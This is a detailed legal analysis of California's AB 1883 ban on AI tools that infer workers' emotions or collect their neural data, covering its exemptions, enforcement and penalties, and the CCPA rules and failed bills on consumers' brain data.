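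The grammar slightly favors the broad reading, because courts often attach a condition to the nearest phrase, which here is "otherwise." Courts also try to give every part of a statute some effect. Under the narrow reading, this sentence would have none, because it would only permit what subdivision (a) never banned.

The bill's history up to July seems to support the same reading. In April the sentence allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that drew inferences from a worker's emotions, neural data or several other things. The July amendments deleted that limit, and the official summary printed with the July text described safety uses as exempt. On 13 August that description disappeared from the summary, although the sentence itself stayed the same. Someone may have noticed that the summary was wrong, or may only have been tidying it up.

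A change to the bans better explains the July deletion. In April the bans covered tools with or without AI, so employers needed the safety sentence, which let them use a safety device that collected neural data if no AI drew inferences from the data. In July, lawmakers limited the bans to tools that use AI. A headband without AI was then lawful even without the safety sentence, so the drafters could replace the long condition with a short reference to subdivision (a). On this account, they kept the April result in fewer words, and a headband that uses AI broke the rule in both versions.

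Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the April sentence in their analysis of the bill. They wrote that employers could use surveillance technology for safety or security "as long as it is not used for the prohibited purposes," and that the sentence was meant to clarify that the bill didn't ban such technology altogether. The sentence was therefore written to reassure, which it can do without changing the law. In the same analysis, staff used the SmartCap headband as an example of neural data collection and noted that its maker sells it as a safety tool. A broad safety exception would let employers keep using a product that staff had cited as evidence of the problem. California courts also tend to read worker-protection laws broadly and exceptions to them narrowly.

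The California Farm Bureau's complaint in September that the bill would severely restrain workplace safety tools deserves little weight because the article containing it was wrong about the right to sue.

The narrow reading is stronger, but the outcome isn't certain. The Legislature could settle the question in 2027 by rewriting the sentence, and a published appeals court decision would bind trial courts. The Labor Commissioner could issue guidance sooner, which judges would consider but wouldn't have to follow. Courts would give little weight to a statement from Bryan now about what he meant, since they rarely rely on what one legislator says after a vote.

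Even the broad reading protects the use of a tool only "to ensure safety." It covers a dispatcher who uses the headband's alerts to tell a drowsy driver to pull over, but not a manager who later searches the same alerts for reasons not to promote the driver.

### Aircraft, space and defense work

Section 1583 exempts some surveillance in two kinds of work: developing aircraft for the national airspace, and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. Even in that work, the exemption covers only operations under a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply. Summaries tend to be imprecise about this second condition. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), for example, describes the law much too broadly as exempting "industries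 subject to federal law or contracts."

If an Air Force contract requires a company developing a pilot's helmet to record test pilots' EEG, the company can make those recordings. But it can't use software that scores the mood of its payroll clerks, because the contract doesn't require that. An airline can't rely on the exemption to monitor its crews, because flying passengers isn't developing aircraft.

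The harder cases involve contracts that specify a result but not a method. For example, a contract might require a missile builder to keep exhausted technicians away from explosives. The builder could argue that EEG headbands are reasonably necessary for this, but the argument would be weak if limiting technicians' working hours or using a camera that monitors their eyelids would also satisfy the contract.

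Section 1583 doesn't mention ordinary research. A neurotechnology company that tests its prototype earbuds on its own engineers is using an AI tool to collect employees' neural data. Read literally, the section bans this unless a federal contract for defense or aircraft work requires the tests. Lawmakers probably didn't have these companies in mind, but until they amend the text, the companies would be safer testing on outside volunteers.

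### Six cases

In each of these cases, assume that a private California business is the employer and that its workers are employees.

A trucking company wants its drivers to wear an EEG headband that warns of fatigue. The headband collects neural data and a trained model interprets it, so the company breaks the ban unless the safety sentence allows this use. On the narrow reading, which is the stronger one, it doesn't. If a court adopted the broad reading, the company could use the warnings, but only for safety. The company might try to strengthen its case by having the headband buzz for the driver and store nothing. That would protect drivers' privacy much better, but the device would still have to gather brain signals to work, and AB 1883 doesn't define "collecting" as storing. The company should not use the headband after 1 January 2027 unless the law becomes clearer.

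Focus-tracking earbuds in an office are the easiest case to decide. An August CalMatters article describes devices that, paired with algorithms, predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break. If the earbuds do this with EEG, an employer that gives them to its staff is collecting neural data with AI and has no safety purpose to justify it, even if it calls the project a voluntary experiment. An employee who buys a pair and keeps the results private is free to wear them, because the employer isn't using the earbuds or their data.

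The EMG wristband is the hardest case to decide. Suppose a repair company gives technicians a band that lets them turn the pages of a manual on their smart glasses while their hands are full. The band probably collects neural data, and trained software decodes the gestures. The band could count as a surveillance tool even though nobody is spying on the technicians, because the definition doesn't require spying.

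The company's best argument is that the ban now depends on what an employer uses a tool for, and this company uses the wristband to turn pages, not to collect neural data. A maker of fatigue headbands could try the same argument, since its customers want an alarm and not a store of brain data. But a headband measures the worker to reach a conclusion about the worker, while the wristband carries out a command that the technician gives on purpose. That distinction seems sensible, although the statute doesn't make it. The wristband is probably lawful if the company never receives or stores the muscle signals. The company loses its argument if it starts keeping them to see who works slowly.

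Call-center software that scores employees' tone breaks the ban if the score is about how they feel. The Assembly's analysis for the final vote still lists Bryan's example, Verint's software checking that workers sounded happy, among the tools the bill would regulate. The ban covers "recognizing" an emotional state as well as inferring one, so it would be hard for a vendor to argue that a label such as "happy" or "irritated" rates only a performance, even though an agent can sound cheerful while miserable. The center can still measure speaking speed, interruptions and long silences.

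The ban applies less clearly to software that judges only the customer's mood. It refers to "an individual's" emotional state, which could include a customer's, but the employer must also use the tool "on employees." A call center that wants to keep this feature should at least make sure the software doesn't analyze the agent's side of the call.

A dashboard camera that detects drowsiness from drooping eyelids is lawful on either reading of the safety sentence. It collects no neural data, and drowsiness is probably not an emotional state, so the employer doesn't need an exception. The answer changes if the camera also labels drivers angry or anxious. Assembly staff warned in their analysis for the May floor vote that a security camera whose AI can detect "unease" might lead to enforcement. Under the final wording, that is a risk only if the employer uses the feature. An employer that wants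 to detect road rage would face the same dispute over the safety sentence, but under the emotion ban.

The last case is a disabled employee who writes email with a brain-computer interface, such as the Cognixion headset that some people with ALS use. If the employee owns the headset and the employer receives only the finished emails, the employer isn't using the headset on anyone. The answer should be the same if the employer pays for the headset. State and federal disability laws require employers to make reasonable accommodations, and a court would try hard to avoid reading AB 1883 as forbidding one.

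However, the text contains no exception for disability, so a nervous employer might refuse to buy the headset. Refusing would probably be a bigger legal risk than buying it. The employer should let the employee control the brain signals and the headset's account, and it must not use the headset to track how well the employee concentrates.

### An inventory for employers

Whether a product breaks the emotion ban depends on how the employer uses it, so a list of purchases isn't enough to check compliance. An employer that wants to be ready by 1 January could work through these steps.

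1. List everything that records employees, including trial devices, wellness programs and tools that a staffing agency or vendor runs. Ask each department, because emotion scores can come as one feature of ordinary call, video or vehicle software.
2. For each item, write down which people it records, what its sensors measure, whether it uses AI, which results are switched on, who sees them and how long anyone keeps them.
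3. Ask the vendor in writing whether the product measures brain, nerve or muscle signals, and whether any result describes a mood. Marketing terms such as "engagement" or "wellness" can hide either one.
4. Put each item through the six questions. Stop using those that clearly break the ban, switch off forbidden features in the rest, and send doubtful cases to a lawyer.
5. Keep dated proof of the settings. Add a contract term that stops the vendor from turning on emotion or neural features in an update without permission.
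6. Decide what to do with old recordings. AB 1883 bans collecting neural data, not holding it, but running an emotion model on recordings from 2026 after the ban starts would be a new inference. Deleting them is safest unless another law or a lawsuit requires the employer to keep them.
7. Check the other rules that apply to the same item. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026) covers AB 1331's limits on surveillance tools in bathrooms and SB 947's rules on automated discipline. It notes that a union contract can waive SB 947 on certain conditions. AB 1883 contains no such option, so an agreement with the union doesn't make a forbidden headband lawful.
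8. Repeat the check whenever a vendor adds features, a contract comes up for renewal, or the state publishes guidance on the safety sentence.

For a trucking company, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Item | What it measures | Results in use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab camera | Eyelids and head position | Drowsiness alarm | Keep; confirm that mood labels are off |
| Headband on trial | EEG | Fatigue score sent to the dispatcher | Stop before 1 January |
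| Customer-service phone software | Employees' voices | Speaking speed and a "frustration" score | Keep the speed measure; switch off the score |
| Meeting software | Speech | Written summaries | Keep; tell managers not to ask it about anyone's mood |
| Video interviews | Applicants' voices and words | "Enthusiasm" score | Probably outside AB 1883; ask a lawyer about discrimination law |
| Yard gate | Badge number and time | Entry log | Keep |

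## Enforcing the ban and counting the penalties

An employer that keeps using a forbidden headband after 1 January 2027 risks a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. Section 1582 of the Labor Code, the enforcement section of AB 1883, allows action against that employer by public prosecutors and by the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's Division of Labor Standards Enforcement. The section doesn't define "violation", and its wording on employees' own claims is confusing.

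### From complaint to citation

Suppose a trucking company makes 200 drivers wear EEG headbands, and one driver complains to the Labor Commissioner. The Commissioner "may" investigate but doesn't have to, so the driver can't force the office to act.

AB 1883 uses procedures from four other sections of the Labor Code instead of creating its own investigation procedure. A March committee analysis on CalMatters summarizes these sections. Section 98.3 lets the Commissioner sue to collect wages and penalties. Sections 98.7 and 98.74 cover investigations of retaliation and discrimination, and the citations that can follow. Section 1197.1 covers employers that pay less than the minimum wage. Workers have one year to file a complaint under section 98.7. AB 1883 sets no deadline, so the driver would be wise to complain within a year.

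During the investigation, the Commissioner can order temporary relief to reduce the harm or keep things as they are. For example, the Commissioner could order the company to stop using the headbands and to preserve the recordings as evidence.

If the office finds a violation, it can issue a citation, a written order to pay that doesn't require a trial. Under the minimum wage procedure, an employer has 15 business days to contest a citation by asking for an informal hearing at the Commissioner's office. An employer that loses there can ask a superior court to review the decision.

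### Going to court

The Commissioner can also file a civil lawsuit, and so can public prosecutors, a term that covers the Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys and county counsel. They can sue in any county where the violation allegedly happened or where the employer does business.

Prosecutors' general power to enforce the Labor Code this way expires on 1 January 2029, two years after the ban starts, unless lawmakers extend it. According to an April fiscal analysis on CalMatters, the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, thought it unlikely that it would sue employers under the bill, which would leave enforcement mostly to local prosecutors.

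In court, officials can ask for an order that stops the headbands while the case continues, and for attorney's fees, costs and punitive damages. The clause on punitive damages is badly drafted because it allows "injunctive relief, including punitive damages", although an injunction is an order to do or stop doing something, not an award of money. California courts usually award punitive damages only in addition to compensation for actual harm and on clear proof of malice, oppression or fraud. AB 1883 mentioned compensation only in the clause on workers' right to sue, which lawmakers deleted on 13 August.

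Wilson Turner Kosmo reads the final text as letting officials seek "damages including punitive damages", but a judge could easily disagree. Government employers have an extra defense, because a separate California statute generally protects public bodies from punitive damages.

Cities and counties can pass ordinances that protect employees at least as well as the state ban does. A city could require employers to announce every sensor they use, set a higher penalty, or let employees sue.

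### Whether an employee can sue

Until 13 August, the bill allowed a worker or the worker's union to sue for damages. The Senate removed this "private right of action," according to the Assembly's analysis for the final vote, on CalMatters.

Under the enacted text, however, "an employee", the Commissioner or a prosecutor may recover the $500 either as a statutory penalty paid to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not as both for the same violation.

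This wording resembles an earlier law on employers that deliberately misclassify employees as contractors. In its summary of that law, AB 594, the California Legislature (2023) explained that an employee could recover the penalty as a statutory penalty through an informal hearing at the Commissioner's office, rather than a lawsuit, while the Commissioner could recover it as a civil penalty. Earlier versions of AB 1883 referred to section 98, which provides for these hearings, but the 21 August amendments removed the reference. The sentence about recovering penalties still mentions employees, but the bill no longer refers to the usual way for them to do so. The most natural reading now is that the Commissioner or a prosecutor pursues the penalty and can have it paid to the employee.

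Lawmakers also showed in another bill that they knew how to let employees claim penalties. SB 1444, which Newsom signed on 27 August, expressly lets an individual employee recover the civil penalties for deliberate misclassification, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026).

The Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) may still let employees sue. Its main rule, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), lets an "aggrieved employee" sue for certain civil penalties on behalf of themselves and their coworkers. The penalties must be in the Labor Code, and the Labor and Workforce Development Agency, or any of its departments or divisions, must be able to assess and collect them. AB 1883 appears to fit because it is part of the Labor Code and its $500 penalty can be a civil penalty. The Commissioner's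 division belongs to the Department of Industrial Relations, which is part of that agency, as LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 594* (2023) shows.

Workers may still be able to sue under PAGA, although an employer would object that lawmakers can't have deleted one right to sue and meant to leave another in place. PAGA applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The deleted clause let workers claim damages for their own losses, whereas a PAGA plaintiff stands in for the state and claims the state's penalties. Lawmakers have also expressly exempted some penalties from PAGA, including those under workers' compensation law, and AB 1883 has no such exemption.

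PAGA therefore probably applies, but the question isn't settled. Neither Wilson Turner Kosmo nor Barnes & Thornburg mentions PAGA in its account of AB 1883, and no court has heard a case under the law because it hasn't taken effect.

Before bringing a PAGA case, an employee must notify the state and the employer. The law firm Seyfarth explains that an aggrieved employee is someone who worked for the employer and against whom it allegedly committed a violation, so a driver who never wore a headband couldn't bring the case. An arbitration agreement can move the driver's own part of the claim out of court. Since a 2024 reform, employees generally receive 35% of the penalties and the state gets the rest. If the penalty for the 200 drivers came to $100,000, each would get $175.

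Employees can sue under some laws other than AB 1883. California's constitution protects privacy, and people can enforce that right against private companies, though they have to prove a serious invasion. A driver fired for reporting the headbands could sue under the state's whistleblower law.

### What counts as one violation

The statute doesn't say whether $500 is the price of a whole headband program, one employee, one shift or one recording. For 200 employees who each work 20 eight-hour shifts over four weeks, the choice makes an enormous difference:

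| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | 1 | $500 |
| Each employee | 200 | $100,000 |
| Each employee in each two-week pay period | 400 | $200,000 |
| Each employee on each shift | 4,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Each four-second window of EEG | 28.8 million | $14.4 billion |

The first and last rows are implausible. A total of $500 would be trivial for a company with 200 drivers, and $14.4 billion would almost certainly exceed the constitutional limits on excessive fines. Counting by pay period has some support by analogy, because California counts minimum wage penalties that way, but AB 1883 borrows only the procedure from the minimum wage section.

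The April amendments deleted "per employee" from the bill's penalty clause. An employer could argue that lawmakers must have done this to stop officials from multiplying the penalty by the number of employees, since they still use the phrase elsewhere. Gibson Dunn's *2026 California Employment Law Update* reports that it appears in SB 294, a 2025 law on workers' rights notices and emergency contacts.

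However, the enacted text still provides for a penalty "paid to the employee", which makes the most sense if each violation affects one employee. A 1973 California Supreme Court decision also supports counting people. The court was interpreting a false advertising law that set a penalty "for each violation" without defining what counted as one violation. In that case, which involved door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the court counted the customers who heard the false statements, not the separate statements.

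On that approach, the trucking company would face up to $100,000. Counting by shift would be easier to justify if the company kept using the headbands after a citation, because it would then be choosing to break the law again each day. Barnes & Thornburg warned that the total could rise quickly if officials count violations per employee, per use or per incident.

The Commissioner or a court can impose less than these maximum amounts. In a PAGA case, an employer that had already taken all reasonable steps to comply, such as auditing its practices and training its supervisors, could generally cap the penalty at 15% of the amount sought, or $15,000 if $100,000 was sought.

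How well the penalty deters an employer depends partly on what the monitoring costs. If the headbands and a year of software cost $1,000 per driver, a price chosen only for illustration, the program would cost $200,000. A penalty counted by employee would be half of that, and one counted by shift would be ten times as much. An employer that expected large savings from monitoring might treat a $100,000 penalty as another business expense. A court order to stop would be harder to dismiss because it would make the whole $200,000 investment useless.

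### How a violation comes to light

AB 1883 does not require employers to disclose which sensors they use. The two bills that would have required them to disclose their tools, AB 1898 and SB 238, stalled.

Officials will therefore depend heavily on workers' complaints. These should work reasonably well for headbands, because drivers know when they are wearing one, but they will work much less well for emotion software. A call-center agent may notice prompts to sound warmer, but if the software sends its scores only to a supervisor, the agent may never know they exist.

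Employees of businesses that the CCPA covers can ask for the specific pieces of personal information their employer has collected about them, and CalPrivacy enforces this right. The response could include EEG recordings or "frustration" scores. The CCPA generally doesn't cover government employers, but journalists and unions can use public records requests to get an agency's purchase orders and contracts.

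Vendor contracts and invoices can show which features an employer paid for, but they don't prove that it used them, and since August the emotion ban has depended on use. The software's settings, its reports to managers, and managers' messages about the scores would be better evidence.

A headband's device log could prove that an employer violated the ban and how many times. A typical log would show which employee used which device and when each recording began and ended. In the trucking example, it would contain 4,000 entries, one for each driver on each shift. The vendor may have a copy in its cloud, so an investigator could compare the two if the employer's log had gaps.

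SB 1316, another new law, may discourage employers from withholding evidence. According to California Employment Law Report, it prevents an employer from using records at a Labor Commissioner retaliation hearing if the employer failed to hand them over when the Commissioner asked. Because the statute is about retaliation, it would clearly help a driver punished for complaining. It is less certain whether it also covers an AB 1883 case that only uses the retaliation procedure.

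### Money and staff

The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that enforcement would cost the Commissioner's division $2.6 million in the 2026–27 fiscal year and $2.5 million a year after that. The division would have to collect 5,000 penalties a year at the $500 maximum to match its annual cost. The committee made its estimate when the bill still required the Commissioner to enforce the ban. Enforcement is now optional, so the division could spend much less. AB 1883 provides no money, so the funds have to come through the state budget.

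The same committee estimates that an eight-hour court day also costs the courts about $10,500, which equals 21 maximum penalties. A prosecutor therefore has little reason to go to trial over a single employee and would do better to choose an employer with hundreds.

The state's expected costs as an employer fell as the bill shrank. In April, Assembly fiscal staff thought checking and replacing the state's own surveillance tools would cost more than $150,000, with especially high costs for prisons. By August, the Senate committee expected minor costs, if any.

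The Commissioner's office mainly enforces wage laws and protects workers from related retaliation, and AB 1883 generally falls outside that scope, according to the April analysis. Investigators who normally compare hours with pay may have to work out whether a "focus score" came from EEG or from mouse movements. AB 1331 and SB 947, two of the other laws in Xinhua's report on the September signings, also add to the office's enforcement work.

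The Labor Commissioner's Office was already struggling with wage claims, its main job. In 2024 the California State Auditor reported that the office had about 47,000 unresolved claims in mid-2023 and often took two years or longer to process one, although state law allows 135 days. The backlog may have changed since then, and it doesn't include surveillance complaints. But the office might reasonably put wage claims ahead of a complaint about sensor headbands. If PAGA turns out not to apply, a driver whose complaint is waiting there would depend on a prosecutor choosing to take the case.

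## Limiting what companies do with customers' brain data

AB 1883 protects people only as employees. Someone who buys a sleep headband to use at home has to rely on the CCPA, which generally lets a company collect, analyze and sell brain data unless the customer objects. Lawmakers tried to set firmer limits with two bills, SB 44 and AB 1542, but both failed.

### What SB 1223 changed

SB 1223 made neural data sensitive personal information from 1 January 2025, giving it the same heightened protection as other data in that category, according to the *California Legislative Session Roundup* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group.

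SB 1223 had a modest practical effect. If a company could link a brain recording to a customer, the recording was already personal information, so the customer could ask for a copy, demand its deletion or stop the company from selling it. The bill's main changes were to require companies to list neural data among the sensitive information they collect and to let customers limit what companies use it for. Companies still don't need an adult customer's permission to collect or sell neural data.

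### Which companies have to comply

The CCPA covers for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three tests:

- gross revenue above $26.625 million in the previous year, a figure that the state adjusts for inflation every second January;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 California consumers or households a year;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

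A small neurotechnology company can fall below all three of the CCPA's thresholds. Suppose a startup makes $12 million a year selling 40,000 headbands at $300 each, and another $3 million selling the recordings of 30,000 Californians. Data sales make up only 20% of its revenue, so the CCPA doesn't apply and its customers have no right under that law to object. If the startup sold the same number of headbands at $50 each, they would bring in $2 million, data sales would make up 60% of its revenue, and the CCPA would apply.

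The law therefore covers a company that sells cheap devices and makes most of its money from the data, one of the business models Nita Farahany worries about, but it may not cover a small company that sells data only as a sideline. It also excludes nonprofits, government agencies and most medical records, which other laws protect. The CCPA usually wouldn't cover a hospital's recordings from a brain implant, even if it covered data from the same patient's headband at home.

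### What a covered company owes its customers

The first duty is **notice**. When it collects sensitive information, or before, a company must state what kinds it collects, why it collects them, and whether it sells or shares them. A headband maker that mentions only "sensor data" has probably not met this duty.

The CCPA also requires a company's collection, use and sharing of data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the **purpose** of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. CalPrivacy's regulations tie that purpose to what a consumer would reasonably expect. People who buy a headband to sleep better don't expect the company to sell their recordings to a life insurer, so it would struggle to defend the sale even if no customer had opted out. But clear disclosures can change what customers expect, which gives companies a reason to describe their purposes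 broadly.

The limit on **retention** has a similar weakness. A company must disclose how long it will keep each kind of data, or how it decides, and can't keep data longer than its purpose reasonably requires. If that purpose is as open-ended as "improving our algorithms", rather than "scoring last night's sleep", the company may be able to keep the data indefinitely.

The other protections depend on the customer making a request:

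| Right | What the customer can require | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the information, and the kinds of third parties that received it | 45 days, with one 45-day extension |
| Correction | Changes to inaccurate information | Same |
| Deletion | Removal of the information, with some exceptions | Same |
| Opt-out | An end to selling and sharing | 15 business days |
| Limit | Use of sensitive information only for certain purposes | 15 business days |

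For customers under 16, however, a company needs permission before it sells their data. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1542 (Ward) Sensitive Personal Information* (2026), a letter opposing that bill, cites this rule among the CCPA's existing protections.

Even after a customer exercises the right to limit, a company can still use their neural data to provide what an average customer would expect, keep its systems secure, service accounts, and maintain or improve its product. A headband maker could therefore argue that it may keep training its sleep model on the recordings of customers who had asked it to limit their use. Those customers could stop it from using the same recordings to choose advertisements based on their stress levels.

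### The exception for data that isn't used to infer characteristics

Customers can't use the right to limit if a company handles their sensitive information "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer." Such information counts as ordinary personal information, so customers keep the rights to access, correct and delete it, and to opt out.

A headband that scores sleep or stress probably doesn't qualify for this exception, because its software draws conclusions about the wearer. Its maker could argue that "stressed" describes a passing state rather than a characteristic, a word the CCPA doesn't define. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, since one can learn a lot about a person from months of stress scores.

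Meta's wristband fits the exception better. Its software turns muscle signals into commands and doesn't need to infer anything about the wearer. If the company searched the same signals for a tremor that might indicate Parkinson's disease, it would be inferring a characteristic and the right to limit would apply. But customers can't see a company's purpose, so they would have to trust its privacy policy or wait for an investigation.

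### One buyer's requests

Suppose Elena bought a sleep headband from a covered company and decides in January 2027 to find out what happened to her recordings. She should first opt out of sales and limit the use of her neural data, since those requests have the shortest deadlines. The company can ask for the details it needs to find her account, but it can't make her prove her identity, which it could do if she requested access.

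From 1 January 2027, AB 566, a 2025 law described in Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*, will require browsers to offer a setting that lets people opt out of sales of their data on every website at once. Headbands usually send their data through a phone app, however, so Elena should also opt out through her account.

Next she asks for a copy, because she can't inspect data after the company deletes it. She receives her nightly sleep scores, a label of "high stress", and a marketing profile that the company bought from someone else.

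The company might withhold Elena's raw EEG, arguing that EEG can identify a person. CalPrivacy's regulations forbid companies to send unique biometric data in response to an access request, which protects people if an impostor makes the request. But the CCPA's biometric category covers only data used to identify people, so if the company used the EEG only to score her sleep, Elena has the better argument and should get the data.

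Elena then asks the company to delete her data. Until the end of 2026, the company could have kept the marketing profile, because the right to delete covered only information collected from the customer. SB 923 removes that limit from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). The company may keep a minimal record of Elena so that it doesn't buy her profile again. SB 923 also requires online-only businesses to offer a webform or something similar, where an email address used to be enough.

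The company must pass Elena's request on to its service providers and, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, to the third parties that bought her data. To reach other companies that trade in her data, she can use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, which sends one request to all registered data brokers, businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. A second new law, AB 883, requires brokers to check the platform every 30 days instead of every 45, according to WilmerHale.

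Some recordings of Elena's brain activity may remain after all this, because the company can "delete" a recording by removing whatever links it to her. It is doubtful that this works for EEG, which can itself identify people, as the emotion study described earlier found. If someone could reasonably link a recording back to her, it would still be personal information.

The company may also be able to keep a model trained on Elena's sleep data. AB 1008, a 2024 law that EPIC also summarizes, specifies that personal information can exist inside an AI system. That might help Elena if the model could reproduce her recordings, but a model that only labels other people's sleep probably doesn't contain her personal information in the law's sense.

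If the company ignores her, Elena can complain to CalPrivacy or the Attorney General, but she can't sue under the CCPA, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. The maximum fine is $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional or involved a child under 16.

### What companies have done in practice

The best-known evidence predates SB 1223. In April 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which sponsored that bill, published *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review of the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies selling neurotechnology to consumers. It found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Nearly two-thirds could share data with third parties in some circumstances, and only 14 expressly let customers delete their data.

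The review shows what companies reserved the right to do, which may be much more than they did. Lawyers often write broad policies to avoid having to change them later. Some companies may also have rewritten theirs since California's law took effect, so the figures may not describe the market in 2026. But they do explain why lawmakers didn't want to leave the matter to the companies. In April 2025, US senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey drew on the review when they asked the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data.

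CalPrivacy's early fines give some idea of what it expects from companies that receive requests like Elena's. In March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, partly for demanding more information than necessary from people who wanted to opt out. Six months later it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for not giving people an effective way to opt out of the sale of their personal information. Neither case involved neural data. The cases can help a headband maker design a request form, but they don't show whether CalPrivacy would treat a stress score as neural data or accept that a wristband infers no characteristics.

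### SB 44 and the original purpose

SB 44, a 2025 bill by Senator Tom Umberg, would have let companies use neural data from a brain-computer interface only for the purpose for which they collected it. They would have had to delete the data once they had achieved that purpose. The bill died in February 2026.

SB 44 was stricter than the CCPA in two ways. The CCPA lets a company use data for a second purpose if the company discloses it and it fits the context, while SB 44 would have allowed only the original purpose. SB 44 would also have required companies to delete data without waiting for customers to ask. A company that recorded EEG to move a cursor would have had to delete the recording once the cursor had moved, so it couldn't later sell the recording or test it for signs of depression.

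The bill had two weaknesses. A company could have chosen a broad purpose at the start, such as "providing and improving our services", and kept the data almost indefinitely. The bill also applied only to brain-computer interfaces, so makers of headbands that only record sleep could have argued that it didn't cover them. Those headbands are a large share of the brain-sensing devices consumers buy.

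### AB 1542 and the ban on sales

AB 1542 was simpler. Its final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, provided that companies covered by the CCPA and their contractors "shall not sell or share sensitive personal information to a third party." Elena would not have had to opt out, because the company could not have sold her recordings.

The bill's one named exception would have let commercial credit reporting agencies sell a Social Security number if they used it solely to link a person to a business the person owned. Because the bill would have banned companies from selling sensitive data, it would also have removed their duty to disclose whether they sold it. *California Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes this too broadly as removing the notice requirement for sensitive information. Companies would still have had to list what sensitive information they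 collected and for what purposes.

A company could still have passed neural data to a service provider, such as a cloud storage firm that works under contract and can't use the data for its own purposes. The CCPA also doesn't treat the transfer of customer data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale, so a larger company could have bought a headband maker and acquired its recordings.

The bill may have had another, unintended gap. It put the ban in the same section of the CCPA as the right to limit, and the exception for data that isn't used to infer characteristics applies to that whole section. A game company that recorded EEG only to move a player's cursor could have argued that the ban didn't cover its recordings, even if the buyer planned to run a mood model on them. CalPrivacy could have answered that selling data to someone who wants to infer moods counts as processing it for that purpose.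 Anyone who revives the bill could avoid the dispute by giving the ban its own section.

### Supporters and opponents

Three groups sponsored AB 1542: Consumer Reports, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Asian Americans Advancing Justice Southern California. More than 30 organizations supported it by April, including unions and groups that defend immigrants and abortion rights. Many were concerned with location data. A California Legislature analysis includes the argument that companies sell records of people's visits to protests, reproductive health clinics and shelters, and that federal immigration agents have bought such data.

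CalPrivacy's staff recommended that its board support the bill. In *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2026) argued that a ban would protect everyone automatically and reduce the damage from data breaches. As evidence of the risk, the memo cites four companies that the Federal Trade Commission took action against in 2024 for selling sensitive location data. One of them, InMarket, opposed AB 1542 unless lawmakers amended it.

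The opponents included insurers, retailers, credit unions, technology companies and most of the advertising industry. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for 11 organizations in June, warned that the bill could block fraud checks that compare activity across many shops, disaster relief that depends on location data, and university research on disease. It argued that the CCPA was meant to give consumers control of their data, and that a ban would take that control away. The Chamber wanted more enforcement if some companies ignored the law, and more education if some consumers didn't know their rights.

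Elena's case shows the weakness of that last argument. Even a well-informed customer has to make several requests of every company that holds her data, including companies she can't know about because she has never dealt with them. The Chamber's cloud storage example was weak, because the Chamber concedes in its letter that companies could still have used service providers. Its fraud example was stronger, since a network that pools data from many shops may use the data too independently to count as any one shop's service provider.

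The debate hardly touched on neural data. The Chamber's letter, Mahoney's memo and the advertisers' request for a veto don't mention it. The ban on collecting neural data at work stayed in AB 1883 partly because no employer defended the practice. AB 1542 listed neural data with location and health information, which many companies sell or use for advertising, so the bill faced opposition from all of them.

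### Whether the ban applied to data that customers agreed to disclose

On 2 September, MediaPost's *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that advertising groups were asking Governor Newsom to veto the bill. Six days later the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group of nearly 80 advertising technology companies, wrote to him that it would ban sales even when consumers had consented.

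The final text limits the ban by making it subject to two passages in the CCPA's definitions of selling and sharing. Under them, a company does not count as selling or sharing information when a consumer uses or directs the company to intentionally disclose that information or interact with a third party.

Under this exception, the ban wouldn't have applied if Elena pressed a button to send last night's recording to a sleep clinic, because she would be directing the disclosure. If the app described a university sleep study and she chose to join it, she would probably be directing that disclosure too, even if the university paid the company for the data.

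The third case is a setup screen that asks, "May we sell your recordings to our advertising partners?" Elena taps "yes". She has consented, but the company proposed the disclosure, chose the recipients and will keep the money. It could claim that she directed the sale, but if this kind of consent counted as direction, the ban would only have required companies to get permission. Lawmakers know how to write a permission rule, since they already have one for children's data. A court would therefore probably have held that the ban applied.

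The advertisers were right about this last kind of consent, which matters most to their business. The Chamber's best-known example, a car that can't report its location after a crash even if the driver would have agreed, was much weaker. The Chamber was criticizing the January version of the bill, but a sale under the CCPA requires money or something else of value in return, and sending a car's location to an ambulance usually involves neither.

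It is harder to decide whether people should be able to consent to such sales. Elena is freer to refuse than a truck driver whose employer offers a headband, but she knows no more than the driver does about what future models could find in EEG data. A buyer who keeps a copy of her data may later learn things she never agreed to disclose.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed AB 1542 by 31 votes to 4 on 28 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 44 to 19 two days later. The Senate had enough votes in favor to override a veto, but the Assembly was ten short.

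Law360 quotes Newsom as objecting to a "categorical ban". The Chamber, which opposed the bill, had similarly called it a "categorical prohibition" in June. The same day that Newsom made his objection, he signed SB 923, which makes it easier for people to get their data deleted. The two decisions are consistent if he prefers to strengthen consumers' rights to make requests and let them decide whether to do so.

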